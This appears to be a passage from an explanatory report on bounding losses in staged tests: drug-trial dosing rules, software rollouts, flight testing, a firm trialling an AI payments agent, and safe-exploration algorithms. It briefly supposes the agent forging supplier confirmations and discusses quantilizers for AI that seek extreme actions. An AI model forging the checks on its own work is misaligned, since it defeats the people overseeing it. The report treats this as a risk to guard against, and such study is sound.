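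How much time the waiting adds depends on the design. Suppose six people are to receive a drug and six a placebo, with a day between doses. Treating all 12 one at a time in random order adds 11 days. Treating them in six pairs, with one person in each pair on the drug, adds five. Pairs make it easier to guess who received what, because there are only 64 possible sequences instead of 924. That matters when researchers are judging mild complaints such as headaches, which people on a placebo also report, but much less when they are judging organ failure.

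An official inquiry also recommended giving the first dose of a higher-risk drug to one person and then waiting, as CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports. Europe issued its first guideline on such trials in 2007. It revised the guideline after one person died and five more went to hospital during a trial in Rennes, France, in 2016, according to Research Professional News' *Guidance for early clinical trials changed following death* (2017).

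The European Medicines Agency's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017) covers criteria for stopping a study, review of safety data as they arrive, and rules for moving to the next dose. The guideline has applied since February 2018, according to ECRIN's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017).

Dosing one person ahead of the rest, known as sentinel dosing, is now so common that some pharmacologists think it is overused. In *Sentinel Dosing*, Bonate, Rogge and colleagues (2025) ask whether a broad requirement should be replaced by one based on the risk of each drug. That is reasonable for a drug much like others already in use, but it relies on the risk assessment being right. Before the TGN1412 trial, an immunologist told the ethics committee that the risk of the reaction that later occurred was low. Waiting a day after the first dose adds little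 time to a trial and helps protect the other participants if the assessment is wrong.

The firm can space its payments in the same way. If the agent makes 20 payments and then waits until suppliers confirm them two working days later, a fault costs at most $10,000 before the test stops, instead of $30,000, but the test takes about three times as long.

### Looking at the results during the test

Stopping early requires checking the results before they are complete, and every check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the firm applies a standard statistical test at the 5 percent level once, it will wrongly fail a sound agent one time in 20. If it applies the test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first bad result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19 percent. A false alarm would lead the firm to keep an approval step it doesn't need.

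Peeking at early results is more dangerous when they can be used to declare success than when they can only be used to stop the test for harm. A manager who can declare success on any day the figures look good will probably find such a day, even if the agent is unsound. Early results should therefore be grounds for ending the test because of harm, but never for lifting the restriction permanently.

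#### A test designed for repeated looks

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which people can check after every case. Castellano and colleagues use a one-sided version that can raise an alarm but can't be used to declare anything safe. It compares an acceptable failure rate with an unacceptable one and keeps a score of how much better the unacceptable rate fits the results so far.

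Suppose the firm can accept 1 bad payment in 100 but not 5 in 100. A bad payment is five times as likely under the higher rate, so each one multiplies the score by 5. A good payment is slightly less likely under the higher rate, so each one multiplies the score by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. After n payments, of which k were bad,

score = 5^k × (0.95/0.99)^(n − k).

The score starts at 1, and the firm stops the test when it reaches 20. In this invented run, payments 12, 30 and 41 are bad.

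| After payment | Bad so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 29 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 2 | 7.9 |
| 40 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 41 | 3 | 26.1: stop |

If the true failure rate is 1 percent, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It usually shrinks a little and occasionally grows fivefold, and on average it stays the same. A gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 percent, however often the firm checks the score and however long the test runs. To lower that chance to 1 percent, the firm would wait for a score of 100 instead of 20, but it would take longer to catch a bad agent.

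If the true rate is 5 percent, the test raises the alarm after 73 to 112 payments on average, so it would stop on about the fourth to sixth day. Castellano and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of 74, but it does not account for the score usually overshooting 20. Fewer than one in eight agents with this rate would get through all 200 payments undetected.

These figures assume that the firm learns at once whether a payment was bad. With a lag of two working days, it would learn about payment 41, made on day 3, only on day 5. By then the agent could have made 59 more payments, worth up to $29,500. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, so it is of little use for judging the risk from a single flaw that misdirects every payment at once. For harm as serious as leaked bank details, the firm should stop the test at the first case without waiting for a score.

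#### Independent monitoring boards

In large clinical trials, the interim results are usually reviewed by a monitoring board of doctors and statisticians who have no stake in the result. The board sees the outcomes for each treatment group but the researchers don't, so early trends can't influence how they treat patients. The board meets on a schedule set in advance and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Its statistical thresholds for stopping are often very strict at the first reviews and looser later, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm near 5 percent.

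A board can also act on evidence that a formula would miss. In the TGN1412 trial, all six men on the drug fell ill and neither man on the placebo did. The Royal Statistical Society calculated that, if the drug had no effect, the chance of a result this extreme would be 3.6 percent on one common test and 1.1 percent on another. Under a rule that required less than 1 percent, the trial would have continued. Yet everyone was rightly certain the drug had caused the illness, because placebos almost never cause such reactions and the men fell ill so soon after their infusions. A written stopping rule should therefore set the latest point at which a test must stop and leave people free to stop it sooner.

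In the payments test, an internal auditor could do the board's job, with daily access to the results and the power to freeze the account without asking the team that runs the agent.

### Harms that appear after the test ends

The six men in the TGN1412 trial received a single infusion that lasted a few minutes, but doctors were still recording its effects 30 days later. Some had peeling skin, muscle weakness or numbness after the worst of the illness had passed. Researchers who stop collecting data when the exposure ends would miss harms like these.

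Follow-up should continue after the last exposure for the longest delay before harm is reported that the people responsible think plausible. If a supplier might take 60 working days to report a missing payment, the result of the 10-day payments test isn't final until day 70. Human approval should be required again during the wait. A firm that renewed the test every 10 days because nobody had complained could complete six tests, with $600,000 at risk, before the first complaint arrived.

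The money set aside for losses must also stay reserved for as long as the test counts as open. A company whose total budget covers ten tests at once can start an average of one a day if each test counts as open for 10 days, but only one every seven days if each counts as open for 70 days. Releasing the money sooner would let the company start tests more often, but the combined losses from old and new tests could then exceed its budget.

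Some harms take longer to appear than anyone can reasonably wait. If a drug might cause cancer 20 years later, a trial can follow its volunteers for decades, but long before then doctors will have to decide whether to use the drug. The researchers can still limit how many people receive it in the meantime.

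## Raising exposure in stages

A firm that will accept a loss of at most $20,000 can release 40 payments of $500 at once. If it waits for suppliers to confirm those payments, the confirmed money is no longer at risk, so it can release another 40 without raising that limit. This gives it evidence from 80 payments with a worst-case loss of $20,000. If three payments in the first group go missing, the firm has lost $1,500 and can release only 37 in the second.

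A small first group also reduces the loss if something is badly wrong. An agent that misdirects every payment would lose $20,000 in a first group of 40 payments, but $2,500 in a group of five. Later groups can be larger because the firm knows more about the agent by then.

Raising exposure this way assumes that harm at one stage gives warning of harm at the next. There is no warning if the harm takes longer to appear than the wait between stages, jumps at a threshold, or arises only at scale. The firm's $20,000 limit would still hold, because the firm subtracts each loss from the amount it may release next. Doctors and software companies usually can't cap the loss from each patient or user, so they depend much more on the warning.

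### Dose escalation in cancer trials

In the first human trials of a cancer drug, researchers look for the highest dose patients can tolerate. They usually enrol people with advanced cancer who have no standard treatments left. *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) defines the maximum tolerated dose as the one at which a chosen share of patients have an unacceptably severe side effect. Researchers set that share higher if the side effect is reversible and lower if it could kill. They need to space out the first doses and also need an escalation rule to decide which dose comes next.

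The best-known rule is called 3+3. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces it to a pharmacology course held in Brussels in 1972. In its basic form, it works like this:

1. Give three patients the lowest dose and watch them for one treatment cycle, usually three to six weeks.
2. If none of them has a severe side effect, give three new patients the next dose up.
3. If exactly one does, give three more patients the same dose, and move up only if none of those three has a severe side effect.
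4. If two or more patients at a dose have severe side effects, stop. The dose below is the estimate of the maximum tolerated dose.

If p is the chance of a severe side effect at some dose and q = 1 − p, the trial moves up from that dose with probability q³ + 3pq⁵. This is 71 percent when p is 20 percent. It is still 17 percent when p is 50 percent, because three or six patients are too few to show reliably that a dose seriously harms half of the people who take it.

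The continual reassessment method (CRM) uses the results of all earlier patients to choose the next dose. Researchers first guess the rate of severe side effects at each dose. A formula links the guesses, so a result at one dose changes the estimates for all the others. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) tests a version in which each estimate is the initial guess raised to a power calculated from the patients' results.

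Suppose the guesses for three doses are 4, 9 and 20 percent, and the target is 20 percent. If early patients do worse than expected and the power falls from 1 to 0.5, the estimates become 20, 30 and 45 percent. The next patient would then get the first dose instead of the third.

The continual reassessment method (CRM) gives each patient the current best estimate of the tolerated dose, which can easily be too high. Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) deliberately uses a lower dose. The next patient gets the highest dose whose estimated chance of exceeding the tolerated dose is no more than a set level, often 25 percent. A 25 percent level amounts to treating a dose that is 10 mg too high as three times as bad as one 10 mg too low.

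Researchers can relax the level as they learn. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a trial of the drug R115777 in which the level started at 30 percent and rose in small steps to 50 percent. After 33 patients, the next dose was 328 mg per square metre of body surface, but the 95 percent range for the tolerated dose was still about 160 to 536.

#### How the three methods compare

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated all three methods on three invented drugs. Each cell of the table shows how often the method found the right dose, followed by the average share of patients who received more than that dose.

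| Severe side effects one dose below, at, and one dose above the right dose | 3+3 | CRM | EWOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, 20%, 71% | 68% / 18% | 76% / 9% | 70% / 12% |
| 6%, 20%, 42% | 49% / 23% | 74% / 15% | 57% / 30% |
| 9%, 20%, 34% | 37% / 24% | 54% / 16% | 40% / 36% |

CRM did best on both measures for every drug. Part of its advantage over 3+3 may come from larger trials, since the simulated CRM trials enrolled up to 21 or 24 patients, while the 3+3 trials averaged 13 to 15. All three methods found the right dose less often when neighbouring doses were similar, although choosing the wrong dose does less harm in that case.

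For two of the three drugs, EWOC overdosed more patients than the other methods did, even though it was designed to prevent overdosing. Tighiouart and Rogatko cite other simulations in which it overdosed fewer patients than CRM, though with a fixed level it approached the right dose more slowly. The settings may explain some of the disagreement. EWOC limits a probability calculated from an assumed dose curve and a set of starting beliefs, so the actual share of overdosed patients can exceed the limit if either is wrong.

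A method can also fail by being too cautious. *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies* reports 10,000 simulated trials in which the second of four doses was the right one. CRM selected that dose 62 percent of the time and 3+3 only 35 percent. In half of the trials, 3+3 selected the lowest dose, which never caused severe side effects but might have been too weak to help.

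The methods can also lead to different doses from the same patient results. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which one of five patients had a severe side effect at the fifth dose and two of six did at the sixth. The 3+3 rule would choose the fifth dose, two other methods would stay at the sixth, and a model with an overdose limit chose a dose in between. The paper's own model predicted severe side effects in 85 percent of patients at the seventh dose, which nobody had yet received.

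In 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected a trial plan that used escalation with overdose control (EWOC). The agency required accelerated titration instead, which treats one patient per dose until side effects appear and then switches to a form of 3+3. Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues responded in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (2015) with simulations in which EWOC gave more patients a dose close to the best one. When accelerated titration started at too high a dose for the drug, nearly half of its simulated patients had severe side effects.

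Rogatko has a stake in the result because he helped develop EWOC, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also found that a simple form of accelerated titration overdosed 43 to 49 percent of patients. The FDA set two useful conditions that apply even when the model is wrong. Researchers may at most double the dose, and they may not raise it after a third of the patients at one level have had severe side effects, even if the model recommends doing so.

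Model-based methods remain uncommon in practice, according to *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, and 3+3 is popular largely because it is simple. All of these methods also assume that one patient's reaction helps predict the next patient's. Tighiouart and Rogatko found that ignoring an important predictor of side effects in one trial gave many patients severe side effects and many others too low a dose.

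None of the methods limits the total harm. If the target rate of severe side effects is one third and 30 patients receive the right dose, about ten will have severe side effects even if the trial goes to plan. In *Balancing Risk and Reward*, Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) designed a budget for the harm a software release might do, and they knew of no paper on clinical trials that had set one for a treatment.

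### LinkedIn's first release rule

Software companies often give a new feature to a small share of users and expand it if nothing goes wrong. LinkedIn ran more than 5,000 such experiments a year, according to Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, and its teams had used over 300 different sequences of stages in 2015 alone. Xu and colleagues replaced these habits with a formula:

risk = size of the effect × share of users the feature affects × share of those users who receive it

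LinkedIn sets a tolerance for each important measure, such as revenue, and chooses the largest share of users (1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent) that keeps the risk within that tolerance. Suppose a feature affects half of all users and lowers their revenue by 2 percent. Giving it to 10 percent of them carries a risk of 0.1 percent, and giving it to 25 percent carries a risk of 0.25 percent. If the tolerance is 0.2 percent, the feature can go to 10 percent but not to 25. The risk formula also rounds very small shares up to a minimum, so that a very harmful feature can't pass because it reaches few people.

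A sequential test, similar in purpose to the one for payments, lets LinkedIn check the results every day. The test allows up to a 20 percent chance of expanding a feature that is too risky, but only a 1 percent chance of holding back a safe one. If the results are still unclear after seven days, LinkedIn expands the feature anyway. It accepts this risk because it can identify bad features quickly, but the same rule would be reckless for a drug.

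Xu and colleagues replayed the rule on 484 past experiments. The rule took 71 percent of them to the 50 percent stage, where the comparison between old and new is most precise, in about half the time they had originally taken. It flagged the rest as too risky.

A small stage can cost more than a larger, shorter one and still fail to detect the harm it causes. Suppose a feature lowers revenue by 1 percent. Running it for two weeks with 10 percent of users loses as much revenue as 1.4 days at full release, and Xu and colleagues say that LinkedIn still wouldn't detect the drop. Running it for two days with 50 percent of users loses as much as one day at full release and would reveal the drop.

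### One loss budget for every stage

LinkedIn's tolerance applied to the loss per day, so a feature could stay within it and still do a lot of damage over a month. Li and colleagues instead set a budget B for the whole release and a permitted "risk of ruin" δ, which is the chance of exceeding that budget. Writing losses as positive numbers, they require

P(total loss < B) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is a probabilistic bound, not a hard cap. At each stage, the algorithm gives the new version to as many users as the bound allows, up to half of those available.

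**Dividing the risk.** Each stage gets its own permitted risk, Δ. A release stays within budget overall only if it does so at every stage, so the chances of success multiply:

(1 − Δ₁) × (1 − Δ₂) × … × (1 − Δ_T) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the total risk δ is divided equally among T stages, each stage's share is Δ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T). With four stages and a total risk of 5 percent, each share is 1 − 0.95^(1/4), or about 1.27 percent. The shares can also be unequal, and the company doesn't have to fix the number of stages in advance.

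**Dividing the budget.** The company also sets a limit b for the cumulative loss by the end of each stage. This limit can equal B from the start, which allows the fastest growth, or begin lower to keep part of the budget for later stages. With a budget of 500, for example, the company might allow a cumulative loss of up to 400 through the first five stages and up to 500 after that.

**Estimating the loss.** The loss is the difference between how users fared with the new version and how they would have fared with the old one, which nobody can observe. The algorithm estimates the missing half from a randomly chosen control group that keeps the old version. It starts with a belief about the average outcome under each version, with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². After M users with an average outcome of y, the updated belief (the posterior) has

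variance = 1 ÷ (1/σ₀² + M/σ²)

mean = variance × (μ₀/σ₀² + M × y/σ²),

where σ² measures how much individual users vary. The more users the algorithm has seen, the less the starting belief matters.

**Choosing the next group.** The algorithm picks the largest group size m for which

expected total loss + z × uncertainty ≤ b,

where the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the total loss and z depends on the stage's permitted risk. For 1.27 percent, z is about 2.23. Both terms on the left depend on m, and the largest m comes from solving a quadratic equation.

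Li and colleagues' simulations used a budget of 500 points, 500 users per stage, σ² = 10 and a vague starting belief of μ₀ = 0 and σ₀² = 100 for each version. With those values and four stages, the uncertainty in the first stage is √(200m² + 20m) for a group of m people. The 20m term comes from differences between users, which partly cancel out. The 200m² term comes from not knowing the average effect, and it grows much faster because a bad feature hurts all of its users together. The largest group that fits the budget is 15 people.

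If those 15 users and the control group both average zero, the posterior narrows so much that the factor of 200 falls to about 0.7, and the second group can have 250 users, the maximum. If the 15 users instead average 2 points below the control group, the second group can have only about 115.

The second case also shows a weakness. The feature looks harmful, but the algorithm still gives it to another 115 people because the budget has room for the expected loss. The algorithm limits how much a company can lose but doesn't assess whether continuing is worthwhile, so the company needs a separate stopping rule.

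#### What the simulations found

In one simulated release, the new version started out worse than the old one and improved at each stage. Holding back part of the budget led to faster growth overall, because more was left once the new version had become better. Li and colleagues also used data based on a real six-stage LinkedIn release. LinkedIn's staff had chosen the release schedule without a budget, but it roughly matched that of an algorithm that saved most of its budget for later stages.

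In the final version of *Balance Risk and Reward*, Li, Mao and Bojinov simulated 5,000 releases of each of five kinds. Each release had ten stages and a permitted risk of 5 percent.

| Outcomes | Releases that exceeded the budget |
|---|---|
| Bell-shaped | 1.22% |
| Each user's two possible outcomes correlated | 1.52% |
| Only two possible values | 1.30% |
| Moderately heavy tails | 1.24% |
| Bell-shaped, with the new version getting worse at each stage | 18.28% |

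The first four results are well under 5 percent, partly because the proof replaces some probabilities with upper limits. The last is more than three times the permitted risk because the algorithm predicts each stage from the average of earlier ones, so it keeps underestimating a loss that grows.

#### When one user affects another

The guarantee assumes that giving one user the new version doesn't change anyone else's outcome, which is doubtful on a social network. Suppose 100 users get a feature that makes them send annoying messages. Each of these users loses 1 point, and each of the 400 users in the control group loses half a point. The algorithm measures a difference of half a point between the groups and records a loss of 50 points, but the actual loss is 100 + 200 = 300. The spillover adds to the harm and also makes the feature look safer, because it lowers the control group's scores.

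#### When losses have heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails when extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. The heavy tails in the simulation did no damage because the variance was finite and the extremes were mild enough to average out over hundreds of users, but rarer and larger losses don't average out this way.

Suppose one user in 10,000 loses 10,000 points. A group of 250 has a 2.5 percent chance of including such a user, about twice the 1.27 percent permitted for the stage, and the loss would be 20 times the budget. The first 15 users would almost certainly not include one, so the variance estimated from them would be far too low. If the variance is infinite, even a very large sample can't provide a reliable estimate of it. A company that faces such losses needs a hard cap on what each user can lose.

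### Expanding an aircraft's flight envelope

Drug trials and software releases mostly slow down only after harm occurs. Flight-test teams try to stop earlier by predicting each step's results and checking the prediction before they take the next step.

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres in which it may fly. A new aircraft's envelope starts well inside the limits that calculations and wind-tunnel tests suggest. One danger at higher speeds is flutter, in which the airflow feeds energy into a vibration of the wing or tail until the structure breaks, sometimes within seconds. At each test speed, the crew sets off a small vibration. Engineers measure its damping, which is how quickly it dies away, because flutter begins when the damping reaches zero.

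In this invented example, the team raises the speed in steps of 30 knots.

| Speed | Predicted damping | Measured damping |
|---|---|---|
| 300 knots | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 330 knots | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 360 knots | 4.0% | 2.5% |

At 360 knots the aircraft is still safe, but the team should stop and find out why damping fell by 2.4 points in one step instead of the predicted 1 point. At that rate, damping would reach zero at about 391 knots, and the next step would take the aircraft to 390. A rule that stopped the test only after harm occurred would allow that step, and so would a rule that required only positive damping.

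This method needs a measurement that changes before the harm occurs and a model good enough to predict it. Some kinds of flutter start with little warning because the damping drops sharply over a few knots of airspeed. Teams therefore take smaller steps as they approach a predicted limit. Cancer trials often shrink their steps too. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' simulations, the second dose was double the first, but later increases shrank to a third of the previous dose.

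### The payments test in four stages

The firm can run its 200 payments in four stages and halve its tolerance to $50,000. After each stage it waits two working days for suppliers to confirm they have been paid. The last column gives the chance that a fault that independently affects one payment in 20 has shown up at least once by then.

| Stage | Payments | Most the stage can lose | Chance of having seen the fault |
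|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $5,000 | 40% |
| 2 | 30 | $15,000 | 87% |
| 3 | 60 | $30,000 | 99% |
| 4 | 100 | $50,000 | Over 99.9% |

The account holds only enough money for the current stage. Topping it up used to be forbidden and is now part of the test, so someone outside the team should do it. No deposit should exceed $50,000 minus the losses so far. If the firm has lost $2,000 before stage 4, it can deposit at most $48,000, enough for 96 payments. An agent that misdirects every payment would lose $5,000 in stage 1 and would not advance to stage 2.

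The $50,000 limit holds only if the confirmations are genuine. If the agent could forge them, or a thief could impersonate the suppliers, the firm could lose all four deposits, a total of $100,000. Staff should therefore check with suppliers directly, using contact details that the agent can't change.

The firm can also use the flight testers' method. Suppose its approvers have been refusing about one in 100 of the agent's payments. During the test, they review each payment after it has gone out and note whether they would have refused it. In the 60 payments of stage 3, the firm should expect about one such payment. If it finds five, it should pause the test, even if every supplier has been paid correctly.

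At 20 payments a day, the four stages and the three waits between them take 17 working days instead of 10. If the agent is sound, the delay costs the firm about $8,400 in approval work that it could have dropped sooner. In return, its maximum loss falls by $50,000. If the firm would rather keep the $100,000 tolerance, it can double every stage and make 400 payments in total. A clean result would then rule out failure rates above about 0.75 percent, instead of 1.5 percent.

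Li and colleagues' algorithm might allow even larger stages, but it would have to estimate the chance of a loss from the earlier payments. Relying on that estimate is risky when a thief can choose when to act. A dishonest supplier who knew the schedule could behave well for three stages and send forged invoices in the fourth. The earlier stages would give no warning, and only the $50,000 cap would limit the loss.

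## Algorithms that explore within a loss budget

In the staged payments test, people decide how much to risk at each stage. A program that uses reinforcement learning has to make a similar decision whenever it explores, meaning that it tries an action to find out what it does. Some of those actions do harm. Several kinds of algorithm limit that harm, and each relies on something its designers already know, such as the income from an existing method, a setting that is known to be safe, or a policy they trust. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

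### Paying for trials out of earnings

In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a program picks one of several options in each round. It sees the reward from that option and learns nothing about what the others would have paid. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that earns money from clicks on its website. The manager wants to try new designs but cannot afford to fall more than 10 percent behind the current design's revenue at any point. The program must therefore satisfy

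total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × what the current design would have earned so far

in every round, where α is the share the company will risk. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the budget for trials.

Suppose the current design earns 1 a round, a trial may earn 0, and α = 0.1. Each round with the current design adds 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to the budget, and a trial that earns nothing uses up 0.9, so it takes nine ordinary rounds to build up enough budget for one trial. If that trial earns nothing, the company has earned 9 after ten rounds, which is 90 percent of the 10 it would have earned with the current design alone. A trial that earned 0.8 would use up only 0.1, but the budget must still hold the full 0.9, because the result isn't known beforehand.

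Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats three steps:

1. Find the option with the highest reward that the evidence so far makes plausible (its upper confidence bound, or UCB).
2. Calculate the lowest plausible budget after trying that option.
3. Try it if that budget is zero or more. Otherwise, use the current design.

A cruder plan is to use the current design until the budget can cover the worst plausible loss from learning, and then learn freely. Wu and colleagues prove that this plan multiplies the reward lost while learning by a factor of order 1/α, whereas switching back and forth only adds a fixed term of order 1/α, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better than this switching in the worst case.

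The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent, and applies to expected rewards, so bad luck can still push actual revenue below the limit. The permitted loss also grows with time. If the baseline earns 1 a round and α = 0.1, the company may be 100 behind after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 behind after 10,000. A bounded-damage experiment needs a fixed cap on the total loss, so α would have to shrink as the run gets longer. Wu and colleagues call that case "trivially hard", because a fixed budget allows only a limited number of bad trials however long the program runs.

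One version of their method does give a hard limit. If the current option yields a known, fixed reward and no option can yield a negative one, the program can assume before each trial that the trial will yield nothing. The 90 percent floor then holds in every outcome, even if an opponent chooses the rewards. In this version, the proven bound on the extra loss grows with 1/α² instead of 1/α, so halving α quadruples it.

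#### Why the method can be too cautious

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found that Conservative UCB often spends a very long time on the baseline before it explores. In a simulation, a version that knew the exact budget learned almost as well as an algorithm with no loss limit, so most of the delay came from Conservative UCB's pessimistic estimate of the budget.

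Their own algorithm counts the rewards it has received, with a margin for luck, instead of assuming the lowest plausible value for each past trial. When the most promising option is too risky, it looks for another new option that fits the budget before it returns to the baseline. They also consider checking the limit only at set times, such as every few days. Less frequent checks allow faster learning, but the algorithm can exceed the limit between checks.

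*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that returning to the baseline policy may not rebuild the budget straight away if a trial has changed the situation. For example, a robot that has fallen over can't resume its old walking routine until it gets up. The paper also finds that no algorithm can guarantee that it will always earn at least as much as the baseline would actually have earned.

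#### Protecting each person

A limit on total losses can still leave one person with a very bad result. If each round is a different customer, good results for nine customers may offset harm to the tenth. *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires the expected result of every round to be at least as good as that of a known safe option.

Suppose the safe option has a reward of 0, a promising one has an expected reward of 2, and a doubtful one has an expected reward of −1. The program can choose the promising option with probability 1/3 and the doubtful one with probability 2/3, because the average, (1/3 × 2) − (2/3 × 1) = 0, matches the safe option. The person in that round may still lose. The guarantee also depends on accurate prior knowledge of each option's likely reward, which a restriction may have prevented anyone from acquiring.

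### Limits on average cost

A Markov decision process is a model in which each action affects both the reward and the next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, such as the number of collisions, and looks for the policy with

the highest average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d,

where d is the limit. An average limit permits rare, very large losses, but there is also a problem of timing. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that the usual methods generally do not guarantee that a program will stay within the limit throughout its training.

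For example, a program with a loss limit of $100 a run might lose an average of $1,000 a run over its first 300 runs, or $300,000 in total, and then stay within the limit forever. This doesn't matter if the program trains in a simulator, but it defeats the purpose of the limit if the training is itself the experiment.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) set the permitted cost at zero. Each policy update must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest available reduction in cost, which leaves some freedom to improve the reward. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version of the algorithm ends with a zero-cost policy. The proof covers only the final policy, so it does not limit the harm done during training.

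Other methods apply during training. The algorithm in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* keeps the policy within its limits with high probability if the first policy is safe. If it is unsafe, the violation shrinks over time to the permitted level. The paper's humanoid robot and small drone learned their skills entirely in simulation before using them, so the trial and error could not damage either machine.

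Vignola and colleagues generate a finite set of models of how a robot might move and require a plan to meet the safety limits in all of them. The method worked in simulation and on real hardware, but the robot could still break a limit if it behaved unlike any of the models.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers programs that learn from people's judgements. Its algorithm makes a deliberately low estimate of how far the policy is from breaking each limit, and no update may use up more than half of that margin. If each of T updates has at most a probability δ of going wrong, every policy the program tries is safe with probability at least 1 − Tδ. With δ = 0.00001, that guarantee is 99 percent for 1,000 updates but zero for 100,000. A longer run therefore needs a smaller δ, which requires more data for each update.

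### Widening a known safe region

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, works outwards from a setting that engineers know to be safe. Suppose a drone's controller has one adjustable setting, and a performance score below 5 could mean a crash. Engineers know that a setting of 10 scores at least 8 and that the score changes by at most 1 for each unit of the setting. Every setting from 7 to 13 must then score at least 5, so SafeOpt can try any of them.

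If the program tests 13 and the score is at least 7, the safe region grows to 15. If 15 scores at least 5.5, the region grows only to 15.5. The steps become smaller as the score approaches 5. If the score dips below 5 at 18, the program will never reach the settings beyond it, even if the best setting is 25.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) reports the first use of this approach on a real robot, to tune how a four-rotor drone holds its position. The researchers changed the algorithm to work directly with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried setting with a margin of error. The program treats a setting as safe only if the low end of the prediction is acceptable. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to several safety limits at once, and in its experiments the program found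 better settings without trying an unsafe one.

SafeOpt can waste trials because it expands in every direction, including towards settings already known to be poor. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) compared it with methods that expand mainly towards settings that might be better. These more selective methods tuned a simulated drone more efficiently and broke no safety limits, while another method that did not explicitly enforce safety did break them.

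The guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the model being right about how fast performance can change. It would fail if performance jumped suddenly between neighbouring settings or if conditions changed, such as when a gust of wind makes a previously safe setting dangerous. Liaw and Plaut's impossibility theorems show how much damage one step outside a safe region can do when losses have no limit.

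### Staying close to a trusted policy

An AI system told to maximise a score may find an extreme action that its designers never considered. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer design. It starts with a trusted policy, such as the range of actions a person might take, and ranks those actions by expected score. It then picks one at random from the top fraction q.

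MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the main guarantee:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the trusted policy ÷ q.

The bound holds because selecting from the top share q raises the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1/q. Suppose a firm's staff could propose any of 1,000 equally likely plans for cutting the cost of payments. The plan that looks best on paper would breach contracts and cost the firm $1 million, and the others would do no harm. Picking a plan at random has an expected cost of $1,000.

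| How the system picks a plan | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| At random from the top 100 (q = 0.1) | 1% | $10,000 |
| At random from the top 10 (q = 0.01) | 10% | $100,000 |
| Always the top plan | 100% | $1,000,000 |

A lower q gives plans with higher estimated value but permits more harm. The bound also limits only the average loss, so the 0.1-quantilizer still has a 1 percent chance of losing the full $1 million each time it chooses. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly.

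The trusted policy's average cost also has to be low without counting gains against losses, because the bound assumes that no cost is negative. If half of the trusted actions lose $1,000 and half gain $1,000, their average cost is zero, but a quantilizer that picked only from the losing half would lose $1,000 every time.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a trusted policy to restrain a new one. Quantilizer designers have to choose q, but this method uses data from the trusted policy to calculate how far the new policy may depart from it. The user sets an acceptable level of risk but doesn't have to know what kind of model describes the world. The method provably stays within that level with a finite amount of data if the possible loss has a limit.

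Prinster and colleagues tested the method on tasks including answering questions in ordinary language and designing biological molecules. They found that a new policy can explore safely as soon as it is deployed, and that exploring can improve its performance. The trusted policy's data must be relevant to the new policy's situation, so a firm that calibrated an agent on routine invoices could not expect the same guarantee during a wave of fraud.

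### A loss budget calculated in a simulator

Simulators can estimate the loss from a test before anyone runs it. But a simulator may be out of date, and ordinary business records may not reveal this. If a shop sells out, for example, its records show how much customers bought but not how much more they would have bought.

Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study when the owner of a misspecified simulator should test something other than the current policy. They use the simulator to calculate the expected reward under the current policy and with the proposed test, and treat the difference as the test's expected loss. At each review, the total expected loss from the tests must stay within a budget, which can range from zero, allowing no tests, to unlimited, allowing free exploration.

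This price is only a forecast. The real loss satisfies

expected real loss ≤ budget + number of units tested × error allowance,

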